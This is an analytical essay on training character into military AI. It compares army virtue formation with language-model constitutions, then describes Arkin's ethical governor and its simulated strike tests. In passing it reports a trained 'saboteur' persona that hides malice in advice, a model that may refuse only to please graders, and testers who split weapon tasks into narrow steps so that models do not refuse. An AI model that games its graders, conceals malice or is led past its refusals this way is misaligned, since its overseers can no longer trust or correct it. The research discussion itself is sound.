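# Soldierly Virtue and Character Training for Military AI

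## What soldiers must hold back from, and what it means to train an AI's character

Armed forces teach their members both to fight and to hold back, sparing civilians, prisoners and the wounded even when nobody is watching and no written rule quite fits. They aim to instil soldierly virtue, a stable readiness to fight well and within moral limits, which includes courage, honour, self-control and respect for people the law protects. AI developers have begun doing something that sounds similar. They train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, towards a described character, so that the models have tendencies to fall back on when their instructions don't cover a situation. Some of these models now help armed forces choose targets. Whether the method used with soldiers can carry over to them is a question for the law of war, military ethics and AI safety.

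### Two people digging by a road

One night in 2010, in the Afghan province of Helmand, American Marines radioed an officer to ask whether they could shoot two people who were digging beside a road. The officer, who tells the story in *How We Learned to Kill*, was in the first week of a tour there. The Marines reported seeing what looked like packages. Local farmers worked from sunrise to sundown, so it was strange to see anyone out after dark, but the two might have been watering a field.

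The first duty here under the law of armed conflict is to attack only combatants and military objects, which is called distinction (or discrimination, among military ethicists). A farmer is a civilian, and nobody may aim at one, but a civilian who plants a bomb loses that protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. When an attacker cannot tell whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules for wars between states, requires the attacker to presume that they are. The war in Afghanistan in 2010 was not between states, but distinction is also customary law and binds the parties to both kinds of conflict.

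So a great deal depends on what the observer can see. Long War Journal (2011) reported a similar case in which American snipers watched two Afghans dig with their hands near a farmer's home. Then a scarf slipped off what they were carrying and showed a yellow cone with a rope at the top, which one sniper immediately recognized as a bomb. The digging alone had not settled whether to shoot, and the snipers got ready to fire only after they saw the bomb.

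Suppose the two in Helmand are planting a bomb. The farmhouse now matters because proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Two rifle shots on an empty road hardly raise the issue, while a large bomb dropped beside an inhabited house plainly does. Between those cases, a commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which are different kinds of thing. The law also requires precautions. Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target, which can mean waiting ten minutes for a better look, and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. They must call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

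Now suppose one of the two stands up with raised hands. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, explains in a guide to surrender that nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and nobody may order that there be no survivors. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, killing a combatant who has surrendered is a war crime. The same protection covers people too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

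Doubt works differently in this part of the law. A commentary by the lawyer Michael Cottier, quoted by Case Matrix Network, says that attackers must act on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If a person clearly can no longer fight or defend themselves, attackers must presume that the person is willing to surrender, and no particular signal is necessary. If this is unclear, the person must make the offer to surrender understood, and an attacker in the air who doubts that the offer is genuine need not presume that it is. A machine would therefore be stricter than the law if it had learned only to hold fire when in doubt, and it would break the law if it kept attacking clearly defenceless people until they showed a white flag.

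Soldiers could now plausibly surrender to a machine. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation that used remote-controlled ground robots behind Russian lines. The robots' human operators could judge who was surrendering.

Besides the law, soldiers must follow rules of engagement, which are their force's own orders on when, where and against whom they may use force. These rules cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law, and commanders can later loosen them. Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* describes a strike in Helmand on a man who had picked up a radio and ridden off on a motorcycle. The controller approved it, and a military lawyer judged it lawful under both the law of war and the rules of engagement. By then the American military had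 moved from targeting based on intelligence to "target engagement criteria", which the sight of a rifle in someone's hands could satisfy. Soldiers who show restraint only because their orders require it will show less when those orders are loosened.

### Virtue, obedience and fear

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including new ones. A virtue is a disposition joined to practical judgment. *What is Virtue Ethics and why is it important?*, a discussion aid for project teams in the British Ministry of Defence, follows Aristotle in describing virtues as habits that practice turns into second nature, and practical wisdom as the ability to judge well in varied and complex circumstances. Neither is much use without the other, since a merciful soldier with no judgment would let the bomb-planter carry on, and a soldier with good judgment but no habit of mercy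 might recognise the farmer and shoot anyway.

In *Military virtues for today*, the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn describes an acting sergeant who was overseeing the crew of a Reaper, an armed drone, as it followed a Taliban target on a motorbike. Everyone else present thought the shape on the back seat was a parcel. The sergeant thought it was a child and would not give way, and she was right. No rule could have told her what the shape was. Recognizing the child took a good eye, but standing by an unpopular judgment also took moral courage, which makes this an example of virtue.

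Restraint means not using unlawful or needless force even when one could. Soldiers may hold fire because restraint is part of their character, because they were ordered to, or because they fear a court martial. These three kinds of soldier behave identically on any one night, and only a range of situations shows the difference. The obedient soldier doesn't know what to do when no order fits, and the frightened one changes when there are no witnesses. Olsthoorn reports both criticisms of relying on rules, that they are rigid and that they do little when nobody is watching. Rules can also lead to "crimes of obedience", wrongs that people commit by following instructions without much thought. AI models will raise the same difficulty, since a test of a few situations cannot distinguish a disposition toward restraint from a narrower habit that produces the same behavior in those situations.

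Some military virtues do little to restrain soldiers. The Royal Navy's list is commitment, courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity and loyalty. Olsthoorn objects that most of the traditional virtues on such lists serve the organisation and one's comrades, and put few limits on how soldiers treat civilians. Even respect often means respect for colleagues. A 2006 Dutch military code had service members promise to treat "everyone" with respect, but the accompanying explanation made clear that "everyone" referred to colleagues. Olsthoorn would add wisdom, justice and temperance. An AI model given only a service's official values might therefore not spare civilians.

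### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" covers machines with very little in common, and a trained character makes sense for only some of them.

A narrow target recogniser is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to mark tanks, guns or people in an image. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian units already use to strike targets, and describes one training set of 5 million annotated battlefield frames. A human operator makes the final choice of target, and the software then keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. Kyiv Independent likens this last step to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so such a drone is not one. It would become one if the operator let the same recogniser choose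 the target.

The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. It would be odd to call that a failure of self-control, because the drone's recogniser is a network that turns pixels into labels and can't be trained on a written account of good values. Engineers can give it better pictures, require a higher score before it reports a match, or teach it to recognise raised hands. They can also add a separate check, such as the "ethical governor", a proposed program that would block strikes that break coded rules. These measures may make the weapon safer without giving it a character.

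A language or vision model that advises on targets takes in reports or images and produces words or coordinates, which a person or another program then acts on. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American officials turned to Claude, a model from Anthropic, for advice on targeting decisions in the war with Iran. They did so hours after President Trump had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the government use its products for autonomous weapons.

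An AI adviser does not fire weapons, but its advice can come close to being the decision. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that human oversight of such systems often exists in form only, partly because of automation bias, people's readiness to accept what a machine suggests. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that language models work by statistical inference, so some error always remains, and that they can present false information with confidence. Character training does not remove this problem, and a model with excellent dispositions can still mistake a school for a barracks. But its character could affect how it handles doubt, including whether it mentions a nearby playground, asks for another image or declines to mark the building.

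The adviser may also never be asked the moral question directly. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that general models typically refuse when asked outright to decide on a strike, so the testing company gave them narrower jobs, such as marking targets in frames from a drone's camera. A weapons developer can divide the work in the same way, so that no single request looks like a decision to kill.

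The remaining kind of model directs a weapon. TechSpot describes a demonstration by the American company Scout AI in which software agents drove an off-road vehicle to a set point, released its drones and sent them towards an unarmed truck. One drone set off its charge on impact, and no human intervened while the sequence ran. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says its approach draws on foundation models, the large general models that also power chatbots. In New Atlas, he says the system "keeps the human at the center". Both descriptions can be true if a person states the mission and the machines do the rest, but then any restraint after the order has to come from the machines.

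Advisers and directors can therefore have a trained character when a general language model does the reasoning inside them, but a recogniser cannot. Real weapons may combine the two, and a restrained model that receives the label "armed man" from a recogniser cannot spare the farmer unless it can also see the picture. A military model may not have the same character as its developer's public model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that Anthropic wrote it for general-access models and that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it.

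### How developers train a character

Character training means training an AI model towards a described set of values and traits, so that they shape its behaviour even in cases nobody listed. Large developers disclose only parts of their methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a fuller sequence to test whether later training could undo the result.

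Character training starts with a written description of the character, which developers call a constitution. Maiya and colleagues wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections". Khursheed and colleagues wrote five rules, including being honest and avoiding harm, and varied the stated reasons for following them.

Next, other models turn the description into thousands of examples. Khursheed and colleagues had one model write documents describing the rules in various settings, and trained their own model on these first. They then generated questions to which a rule applied, and had the model they were training answer them with the constitution in its context. They kept only the answers that, along with their reasoning, agreed with the constitution.

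The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The method depends on leaving the constitution out of these examples. The model sees only the question and the good answer, and learns to respond as if the constitution were still there. Maiya and colleagues used pairs of answers. A teacher model that had read the constitution wrote one answer, and the untrained student wrote another without it. Training then made the student more likely to produce answers like the teacher's and less likely to produce answers like its own. They also had the student write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained it on those to fill in details that the ten statements had left out.

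The last step in Khursheed and colleagues' version is reinforcement learning. The model answers new questions, a judge model grades each answer against the constitution, and training shifts the model towards answers with better grades.

For the road in Helmand, the description might include "I do not help to attack a person who is giving up, and I say so when I cannot tell". A generator would write many similar scenes at night, with ditches, yellow cones and raised hands, and a judge would grade what the model did in each. The method has weak points. Somebody has to write the description, and the judge has to recognise a right answer, which is hard for proportionality because competent lawyers disagree about it. The method can also instil bad characters as well as good ones. The eleven that Maiya and colleagues trained included a gentle assistant with a love for all living beings and a saboteur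 that hid malice in helpful advice. Their examples also show manner changing more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined, each in its own voice, but voice hardly matters in a weapon.

### Four views

People who accept these points still disagree about how to act on them. Some favour training character, arguing that a model trained towards restraint can hold back in cases no rule-writer foresaw, much as a good soldier does. Others want fixed conditions, set in advance, that permit or block an attack whatever else the system concludes. Others want an AI that obeys the humans in command and leaves moral judgment to them, so it matters a great deal what happens when an order is unlawful. Sceptics say that soldierly virtue requires something no machine has, so training can produce at most an imitation.

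They disagree first on a factual question, whether a trained disposition lasts when the situation is new, the pressure is high or someone is trying to talk the model out of it. They also disagree on how much of the law anyone can write down beforehand. A ban on firing into a marked hospital looks like something a program could check, but "excessive" does not. They disagree about authority too, because a model that refuses an order may have prevented a crime or disabled a lawful defence, and someone has to answer for either. Finally, they disagree about whether the model's inner character matters. The British discussion aid asks whether an AI that only matches the outcomes of virtue is the same as a virtuous one, and whether the difference matters if it does the right thing. The person standing by the road with raised hands would probably say that it does not, provided the machine does the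 right thing every time.

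## The case for character: how armies build restraint and what an AI could take from it

People who want to train an AI's character start from the ways rules fail soldiers. One is that nobody can list every situation in advance. In a 2008 report for the US Navy on military robots, Lin, Bekey and Abney ask how a robot with a rule against letting people come to harm would know that a medic holding a knife over a fallen fighter is there to help. A programmer could add a rule about red crosses, but would also have to anticipate a medic whose armband has come off.

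Rules can also be too loose, as with the American "target engagement criteria" in Afghanistan, or too strict. In *Military Ethics and Virtues*, Olsthoorn quotes an American report on troops in Iraq who for nearly a month were not allowed to respond to petrol bombs with force. Every group interviewed for the report felt too constrained by the rules. Olsthoorn also notes a tendency for people to think that the enemy's breaches give their own side some extra leeway. Such breaches may lead someone who treats the law as a bargain to abandon it, but they give someone who does not want to kill prisoners no reason to start.

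Rules help least when the person giving the orders is breaking the law. As Osiel (1998) explains in *Obeying Orders*, the law generally excuses soldiers who obey a criminal order unless anyone would see at once that it was illegal. Irregular procedure, the moral gravity of the act and a clear legal prohibition can all make the illegality obvious, but these criteria often conflict. Soldiers who refuse only what a court would punish will therefore carry out some unlawful orders. Cook's (2001) review of the book lists four ways Osiel thinks atrocities come about. One is violent passion among the troops. Superiors are involved in the other three, which are organised campaigns of terror, tacit connivance between ranks, and the brutal treatment of subordinates to make them more aggressive.

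Soldiers sometimes have no superior to ask. Gray, in *Military Virtue in Practice*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, expects future units to fight in small, scattered teams, partly because electronic signals reveal where a headquarters is. Junior leaders will then have to make moral decisions without help. A drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed is in much the same position, so any restraint it shows must already be built into it.

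### Osiel's defence of martial honour

Armies may seem an odd place to look for restraint. Osiel, a law professor who interviewed perpetrators and victims of Argentina's "dirty war", takes this worry seriously. *Virtues and Vices of Military Obedience*, the opening chapter of his book, describes a school of thought that expects officers, if left to themselves, never to give humanitarian concerns enough weight, so civilians must impose universal norms on them. On this view, soldiers owe restraint to other people simply as human beings, and being a soldier adds nothing to that duty. Honour may even make matters worse, because people can display it only in a fight, which gives those who prize it an incentive to think that a fight is necessary.

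Osiel sees some truth in this, but he sympathises more with a rival school that goes back to Aristotle. Its members think that restraint in combat comes mainly from virtues specific to soldiering. Armies attract people whom military life suits. Recruits then practise behaving like good soldiers, perhaps only for show at first, but the behaviour tends to become sincere over time because people want their conduct to match how they see themselves. Recruits can choose whether to join, but the profession's traditions determine what good soldiering means.

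Those traditions change, partly through argument among members. Medieval knights regularly argued about whether a particular warrior had behaved shamefully. Writing in the 1990s, Osiel found wide agreement in the US Army about what proportionality required once soldiers considered specific facts and a specific weapon. If he was right, a shared practice can settle some cases that a legal definition of "excessive" leaves open.

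Honour of this kind restrains soldiers because it makes cruelty a professional failure. Soldiers who shoot a prisoner have not only broken the law but also failed at the work they take most pride in. Fear of a trial restrains them less. Cook quotes Osiel's conclusion that preventing atrocity depends much less on whether soldiers foresee prosecution than on how armies organise them before and during combat. This only partly supports the character view, since organisation also includes supervision and clear orders. In some of Osiel's examples, subordinates who received unclear orders avoided war crimes by asking for clarification. An AI could adopt that habit without any theory of honour.

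Osiel treats honour as a bundle of virtues and relies on practical wisdom to determine which should govern in a given case, so it matters which virtues the bundle contains. Olsthoorn calls loyalty a "gray virtue" because it can serve good and bad causes alike, and most armies teach loyalty to the group more than loyalty to a principle. Even respect can do harm. In *Military virtues for today*, Olsthoorn describes Western soldiers in Afghanistan who regularly saw powerful men keeping boys for sexual abuse. One soldier recalled that nobody discussed this in training, though they were taught to respect local culture. But Afghan law forbade the practice, and most Afghans thought it immoral.

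This is why Olsthoorn wants wisdom, justice and temperance on the list, to correct the other virtues. A reviewer of a newer book on military virtues, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019), similarly argues that Reaper crews need justice, mildness and practical wisdom to judge when to use force, whether or not they need physical courage. An AI developer who trains hard on a single good-sounding trait, such as deference to the customer, takes the same risk as an army that teaches only respect.

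### How an army forms character

The Australian Army is now trying to do this deliberately. In September 2024 its chief, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, ordered a review of the profession, partly to instil a "virtue ethic" suited to modern war. Gray thinks the army's present teaching is inadequate for this. Soldiers sit through repetitive modules and slides, and the official guide to ethical decisions has them check legality, intention and values in sequence. A corporal under fire would not have time to work through these checks, though they might suit a planning staff.

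Armies usually begin by having recruits swear an oath and learn a list of values. Wallach (2012) finds that the duties of chivalry survive in American codes as courage, trustworthiness, mercy, courtesy and loyalty. Military academies teach these values through honour codes, and the law backs them with offences such as conduct unbecoming an officer. Because of the oath, soldiers who later do wrong have also broken their word.

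Drill then turns some of this into habit. Soldiers can practise searching and guarding prisoners until they do it the same way even when exhausted. Gray wants enough repetition to make good conduct instinctive and fast, because an army that decides more quickly than its enemy has an advantage. The emphasis on speed is a reason for caution about the whole programme, since practice can make people quick without making them restrained. Restraint depends on whether they have rehearsed holding fire as often as opening it.

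Stories help recruits understand what words like "courage" mean in practice. An instructor can tell them about the acting sergeant who insisted that the parcel on the motorbike was a child, and about the Australian special forces who killed 39 civilians in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. Recruits learn from the first story that moral courage may mean annoying everyone in the room, which they would not learn from seeing the word "courage" on a poster.

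Case discussion makes soldiers apply what they have learned and give reasons to people who may disagree with them. Gray wants soldiers to argue about dilemmas from combat and humanitarian operations during rehearsals and the reviews that follow an exercise, so that ethics is part of the job. Simulations can add confusion and consequences.

Gray puts most weight on the example leaders set. He thinks soldiers get their character from the commanders, mentors and peers they imitate, and very little from doctrine. Junior leaders should therefore do the coaching and report how soldiers behave rather than who attended the lesson.

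Finally, belonging to a unit encourages restraint, because soldiers want to be worthy of the regiment and dread disgrace in front of the people they live with. Philosophers disagree about whether acting from these motives counts as virtue. The Romans, as Olsthoorn describes them, thought people needed honour as an incentive to behave well, while Aristotle thought an act done to avoid disgrace was not virtuous. There is also a practical difficulty, because armies teach soldiers to fear their comrades' contempt but rely on a few of them to endure it when the comrades are wrong. Olsthoorn's *Ethics for Drone Operators* quotes a definition of moral courage as the capacity to overcome the fear of shame in order, among other things, to defy immoral orders.

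Gray argues for these methods and does not measure their effects, and whether they change what soldiers do is a separate question.

### A warrior's virtues for robots

Lin, Bekey and Abney considered giving robots this sort of character long before anyone trained a chatbot to have one. They began with robots that meet only a few kinds of situation. Designers can foresee each situation and program a response, so the robot never has to deliberate. They argued that this approach stops working once robots have more autonomy and enter surroundings their designers did not anticipate.

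They then considered ways to give a robot ethics. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid robots to injure human beings, which rules out much of what an army would want from an armed robot. A robot that tries to calculate every consequence may not finish in time. A robot that learns purely by trial and error has no guidance in a new situation. Making the robot altruistic towards everybody would not help either, because armies want it to kill some people.

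They settled on virtue ethics because virtues depend on a role, as good eyesight, in their example, is a virtue in a rifleman. A military robot would need to be fierce towards enemies and kind to comrades, and to tell them apart in situations its programmers had not foreseen. They proposed programming some rules and letting the robot learn the rest. They also noticed that neural networks form general responses from many examples, much as Aristotle thought people form habits, although a network produces an action without an explanation for it.

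When the three describe whom the robot must not kill, they mention friendly people, but most civilians in a war zone are neither friends nor enemies. They discuss civilians elsewhere, but in their sketch the virtuous robot's kindness goes to its own side, which is the same fault Olsthoorn finds in official lists of values.

Their practical advice was also much more modest than the idea. For the foreseeable future, they would give a robot only a partial character and use it only in situations that suited that character. It would steadfastly obey the law of war and the rules of engagement as a stand-in for full morality. So a proposal for virtue ended up close to fixed rules, largely because the software of 2008 could do no better. Language models remove part of that obstacle because they can apply a written description of mercy to a situation that the description does not mention.

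### What AI training has in place of each method

AI developers now have methods that resemble most of the army's. The table pairs each army method with its closest counterpart in published accounts of character training.

| What armies use | Nearest counterpart in AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of recruits | Choice of a base model that has already learned from human writing | The base model can play many characters, including bad ones |
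| Oath | Absolute prohibitions in the constitution | A soldier makes the promise; a developer makes it on the model's behalf |
| Stated values | The rest of the constitution | A navy may list six words, while a constitution can give pages of reasons |
| Drill | Fine-tuning on thousands of good answers | Soldiers rehearse while tired and frightened; the model rehearses mostly in text |
| Stories | Invented documents that describe the values in various settings | Soldiers hear about real people who paid for what they did |
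| Case discussion | Answers with reasons, which a judge model grades | The judge gives a grade and does not argue back |
| Leaders' example | Answers from a teacher model that has read the constitution | Setting the example costs the teacher nothing |
| Unit identity | A name and a stable described character | Copies of one model are not comrades |
| Shame | None | A low grade changes the model without disgracing it |
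| Comradeship, a career, risk to one's own life | None | The model has nobody to protect and nothing of its own to lose in battle |

Askell and Carlsmith do not regret the absence of shame. They hope Claude will care about its values without pressure or fear, and own up to mistakes without tormenting itself over them. They argue that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse, because fear distorts judgment. That is plausible for someone who has to decide quickly whether two people by a road are planting a bomb. But Gray cites the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who thinks soldiers' guilt often shows a sense of accountability for using lethal force. A model that stays calm after a mistaken strike may think more clearly about the next one, but its calm does not show that it will be more careful.

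An AI's lack of comrades and of personal danger may be an advantage, and this is probably the best argument for trying the method on machines. Olsthoorn points out that drone operators can protect local people without putting themselves at more risk, which soldiers on the ground often cannot do. Operators may also feel less pressure from their peers, which makes it easier to be loyal to a principle instead of the group. An AI is even further removed from both pressures. It has no dead friend to avenge and no squad whose crimes it might want to hide. It can wait ten minutes for a better look without fearing for its life, although the wait may still endanger soldiers nearby.

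An AI equivalent of a military career is harder to create than it looks. Armies give people more discretion as they rise, after years of watching them use a little of it. Askell and Carlsmith similarly expect to allow Claude more independence as trust grows. But the next Claude is a newly trained model, so a good record belongs to its predecessor, and people would have to show that the new model had inherited the qualities that earned it. Volunteers also choose to join an army, whereas Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's position differs from an employee's in its rights, its pay and the consent it has given.

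### Judgment and rules in Claude's constitution

Askell and Carlsmith treat the choice between rules and judgment as a trade-off. Rules are open and predictable, make violations easy to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. They also do not require anyone to trust the good sense of whoever follows them. But rules do not cover every situation, and following them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose leads to bad results.

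On balance, the two prefer judgment. They compare a highly capable model to an experienced professional, who can be trusted to work without a checklist. They also believe that training a model on a narrow rule can lead it to think badly of its own character. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude may learn that it cares more about avoiding blame than about the person it is talking to, and then act that way elsewhere. To take a military example, a model that must attach the same warning about civilians to every target, including an empty tank in a desert, may learn that warnings are a formality.

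This is a claim about how training generalises, and Askell and Carlsmith present it as their current understanding. The same is true of their suggestion that values merely imposed by others are likely to crack under pressure. Evidence from trained models could show that these claims are wrong.

The constitution also says that rules are the better choice when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three conditions seem to apply to attacking targets. A mistake kills people, nobody has yet shown that a model's judgment is reliable in battle, and the enemy has every reason to try to fool the model. By the constitution's test, a weapon is one of the clearest cases for rules.

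Defenders of character can accept this. Claude's constitution contains seven "hard constraints", which no instruction or argument can override, as a backstop in case the rest of the training fails. They forbid, for example, helping with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on power grids. None concerns distinction or the treatment of people who surrender, so a military constitution would need its own list. Olsthoorn would not leave everything to virtue either. Armies do not let individual soldiers decide whether to use torture or chemical weapons, however good those soldiers are. A clear rule can also turn a dilemma into a test of integrity, in which soldiers know what is right and only have to resist pressure to do otherwise.

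A sensible version of the character view therefore has firm prohibitions for the plain cases, but it still takes judgment to tell whether a case is plain. Askell and Carlsmith intend the hard constraints to decide only a few flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be crossing the line, and they leave unclear cases to judgment. Many cases on a battlefield are unclear. Anyone following a rule against firing on people who surrender still has to judge whether a man half hidden by a wall is raising his hands or a rifle.

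Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so a Claude model in a targeting system may not have the character it describes. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The spokesperson added that Anthropic did not offer specialised customers alternative constitutions "at this time". Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, admires the constitution as Aristotelian ethics. He also says that no one knows how to train practical wisdom.

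### Rule-following under another name?

Critics object that none of this is really character. They say that rewarding answers that match a written list of traits amounts to giving the model rules for having a good character and training it to comply. They believe real virtue has to develop through practice.

But armies also write lists, make recruits act on them and punish those who do not. On Osiel's account, the recruits have no say in what the list means. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things. If soldiers can begin by conforming to somebody else's standard and end up with a character of their own, a model's training need not end in mere compliance just because it begins the same way.

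Rules also differ from traits in that even a person with no virtue can apply a well-written rule. A cruel soldier can obey "do not fire on people with their hands above their heads", and so can a simple program with a good enough camera. "Be merciful" gives the cruel soldier little guidance, because acting on it requires noticing, for example, that a man with his hands at his sides is too badly hurt to lift them. A trained model that notices this in scenes unlike its examples is doing more than following a rule. But the critics are right about a model that spares only people with raised hands because its examples showed raised hands.

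The objection is stronger when applied to motives. Suppose a model in training declines to mark a school as a target. It may do so because there are children inside, or because it has learned that the graders favour refusals. It gets the same grade either way, and the training may strengthen whichever motive produced the answer. Khursheed and colleagues also checked the model's written reasoning, but this helps only as far as that reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour. Sergeants cannot see motives either, but over months of training they see how recruits behave at night when they are worn out and think nobody is looking.

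Armies promote virtues largely for their results, and Olsthoorn observes in *Military virtues for today* that this makes it doubtful they practise virtue ethics at all. He also wonders whether a victim of torture would care about the torturer's character. Developers could likewise focus on results and leave philosophers to decide whether a machine's virtue is genuine. They would still have a practical reason to care why the model spared the school. A model that did it to satisfy the graders would lose that reason in a war, where nobody is grading it, whereas concern for the children would still apply.

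## The case for fixed rules inside the weapon

People who favour fixed rules would rather not depend on a model's reasons for sparing a school. They argue that armies teach virtue to solve a problem machines do not have. Soldiers get frightened, exhausted and angry, and some have just watched a friend die. They may know the rule about prisoners and break it anyway, so an army has to teach them virtues that they can still act on in that state. A machine never gets into that state, so on this view it needs only the rule, as long as no other part of the machine can overrule it.

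### A soldier without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked out this view in detail in a project for the US Army and in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He claimed that robots could behave more ethically in battle than people do, though he did not expect them to be perfect. The book's publisher, Routledge, says it shows that the first steps towards such robots are within reach.

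Fear is the clearest case. Soldiers who shoot a civilian at a checkpoint often say they thought they were about to die, and the law may accept this as a justification or an excuse. Arkin argues that a robot never needs this defence. It can let an approaching car come closer at the risk of being destroyed, because it should put civilian lives above its own existence. It also has no anger to act on. Arkin relied partly on surveys of American soldiers in Iraq to argue that such emotions lead to abuse.

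He admits that nothing guarantees builders will give a robot these priorities. A robot does not fear for itself, but an army with only a few robots may set them to shoot early to avoid losing them.

A lack of emotion also does not help prevent the organised campaigns of terror on Osiel's list. An emotionless machine could carry one out very efficiently if its owners loaded rules for doing so.

### How the ethical governor works

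Arkin's main invention is the ethical governor, which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine running at a safe speed. The robot's ordinary software, the controller, picks an action. If the action is lethal, the governor either lets it through to the weapons or blocks it. Arkin describes this as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion. The controller can be as aggressive as its users want. In the tests, Arkin and two colleagues set it to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

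The governor's constraints are either prohibitions, which forbid an attack, or obligations, which require one. Prohibitions come from the law of war or the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description for human readers, a note of its source, an on/off switch and a logical formula. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has the formula "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". An attack would break this rule if the robot has identified the target as an enemy and the target is close to a protected site.

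The governor's prohibitions from the law of war stay in a permanent store, and changing them takes special permission from two people. The rules of engagement go into a temporary store for each mission. An operator can override a constraint with the on/off switch, so these limits bind the machine more tightly than they bind its owners. The governor only checks whether formulas are true, whereas later proposals for "law-following AI" would have a model work out what the law requires.

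It gets its facts from the robot's sensors and maps. For each possible target, the sensors supply a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold, τ, for each class. The governor then goes through its checks in a fixed order:

1. Humans must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need.
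2. The certainty must reach the threshold, so that λ ≥ τ. If it falls short, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. Every active prohibition must come out false. A single true one blocks the attack.
4. At least one active obligation must come out true. If none does, the robot carries on with its mission without firing.
5. There must be a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians within a set limit.

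The robot may fire only if the proposed attack passes all five checks. Under the fourth, it holds fire even on a lawful target unless the mission's rules require an attack. But this check leaves little room for a kind of restraint that soldiers sometimes show. A soldier may let a lawful target go because killing him would achieve nothing, whereas the governor can do this only if the people who wrote the obligations anticipated the case and excluded it.

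If a prohibition blocks the attack because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program changes the target's status to noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The fifth check is Arkin's version of proportionality. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It throws out any that would break a prohibition, scores the rest by the deaths and damage they would cause, and keeps the one with the lowest score. If that score is still too high, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

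A table determines what counts as too high. It grades the military need for destroying a target from 1 to 5, and the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. The robot may cause no collateral damage at level 1, at most low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin and his colleagues made these values up for the demonstration, but somebody would have to choose the values in a similar table for a real governor.

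### The funeral and the convoy

The researchers tested the governor in a simulation in which an unmanned aircraft flies along a set route, looking for enemies to attack in two designated kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The enemy units in the area are small, so the military need is only level 2.

In the first kill zone, the aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. It identifies them with high confidence, and the controller orders an attack. The governor then turns the scene into statements its formulas can use: the target is inside the kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is a gathering of troops, and it is near a cultural landmark.

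Next, the governor retrieves the active prohibitions. The rule against attacks outside the mission boundaries comes out false because the fighters are inside them. The cultural property rule comes out true because the program counts the cemetery as a landmark and the target is a confirmed enemy. The governor therefore suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or comparing weapons. The aircraft resumes its patrol, and the planning software receives the reason.

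Many people would agree with this outcome, but it is odd that the program reached it because the fighters were in a cemetery. If the funeral had taken place in an unmarked field, this prohibition would not have applied and the attack would have gone on to the next check. The rule is stricter here than the law, which does not make fighters immune just because they are near a grave, and people who favour fixed rules are usually content to err on the side of strictness. A soldier might think about the families among the mourners, or about what the village will do after an attack on a funeral. The governor can take account of these things only if somebody has turned them into inputs.

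In the other test, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. At first no prohibition applies, but an obligation does: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The program then compares weapons. The researchers rated the bomb 90 percent effective against a small convoy and the Hellfire missile 20 percent, but the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away and the missile only up to 20 feet. The program discards release points where the bomb would damage the hospital. It eventually finds one that spares both buildings, though the bomb may still kill the people in the taxi. The aircraft attacks because the table allows some civilian harm at this level of need.

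The governor worked as its designers intended in both tests. The second test also shows that people decided the fate of the taxi's passengers beforehand, when they wrote the table and graded the convoy.

### A robot with a guilt value

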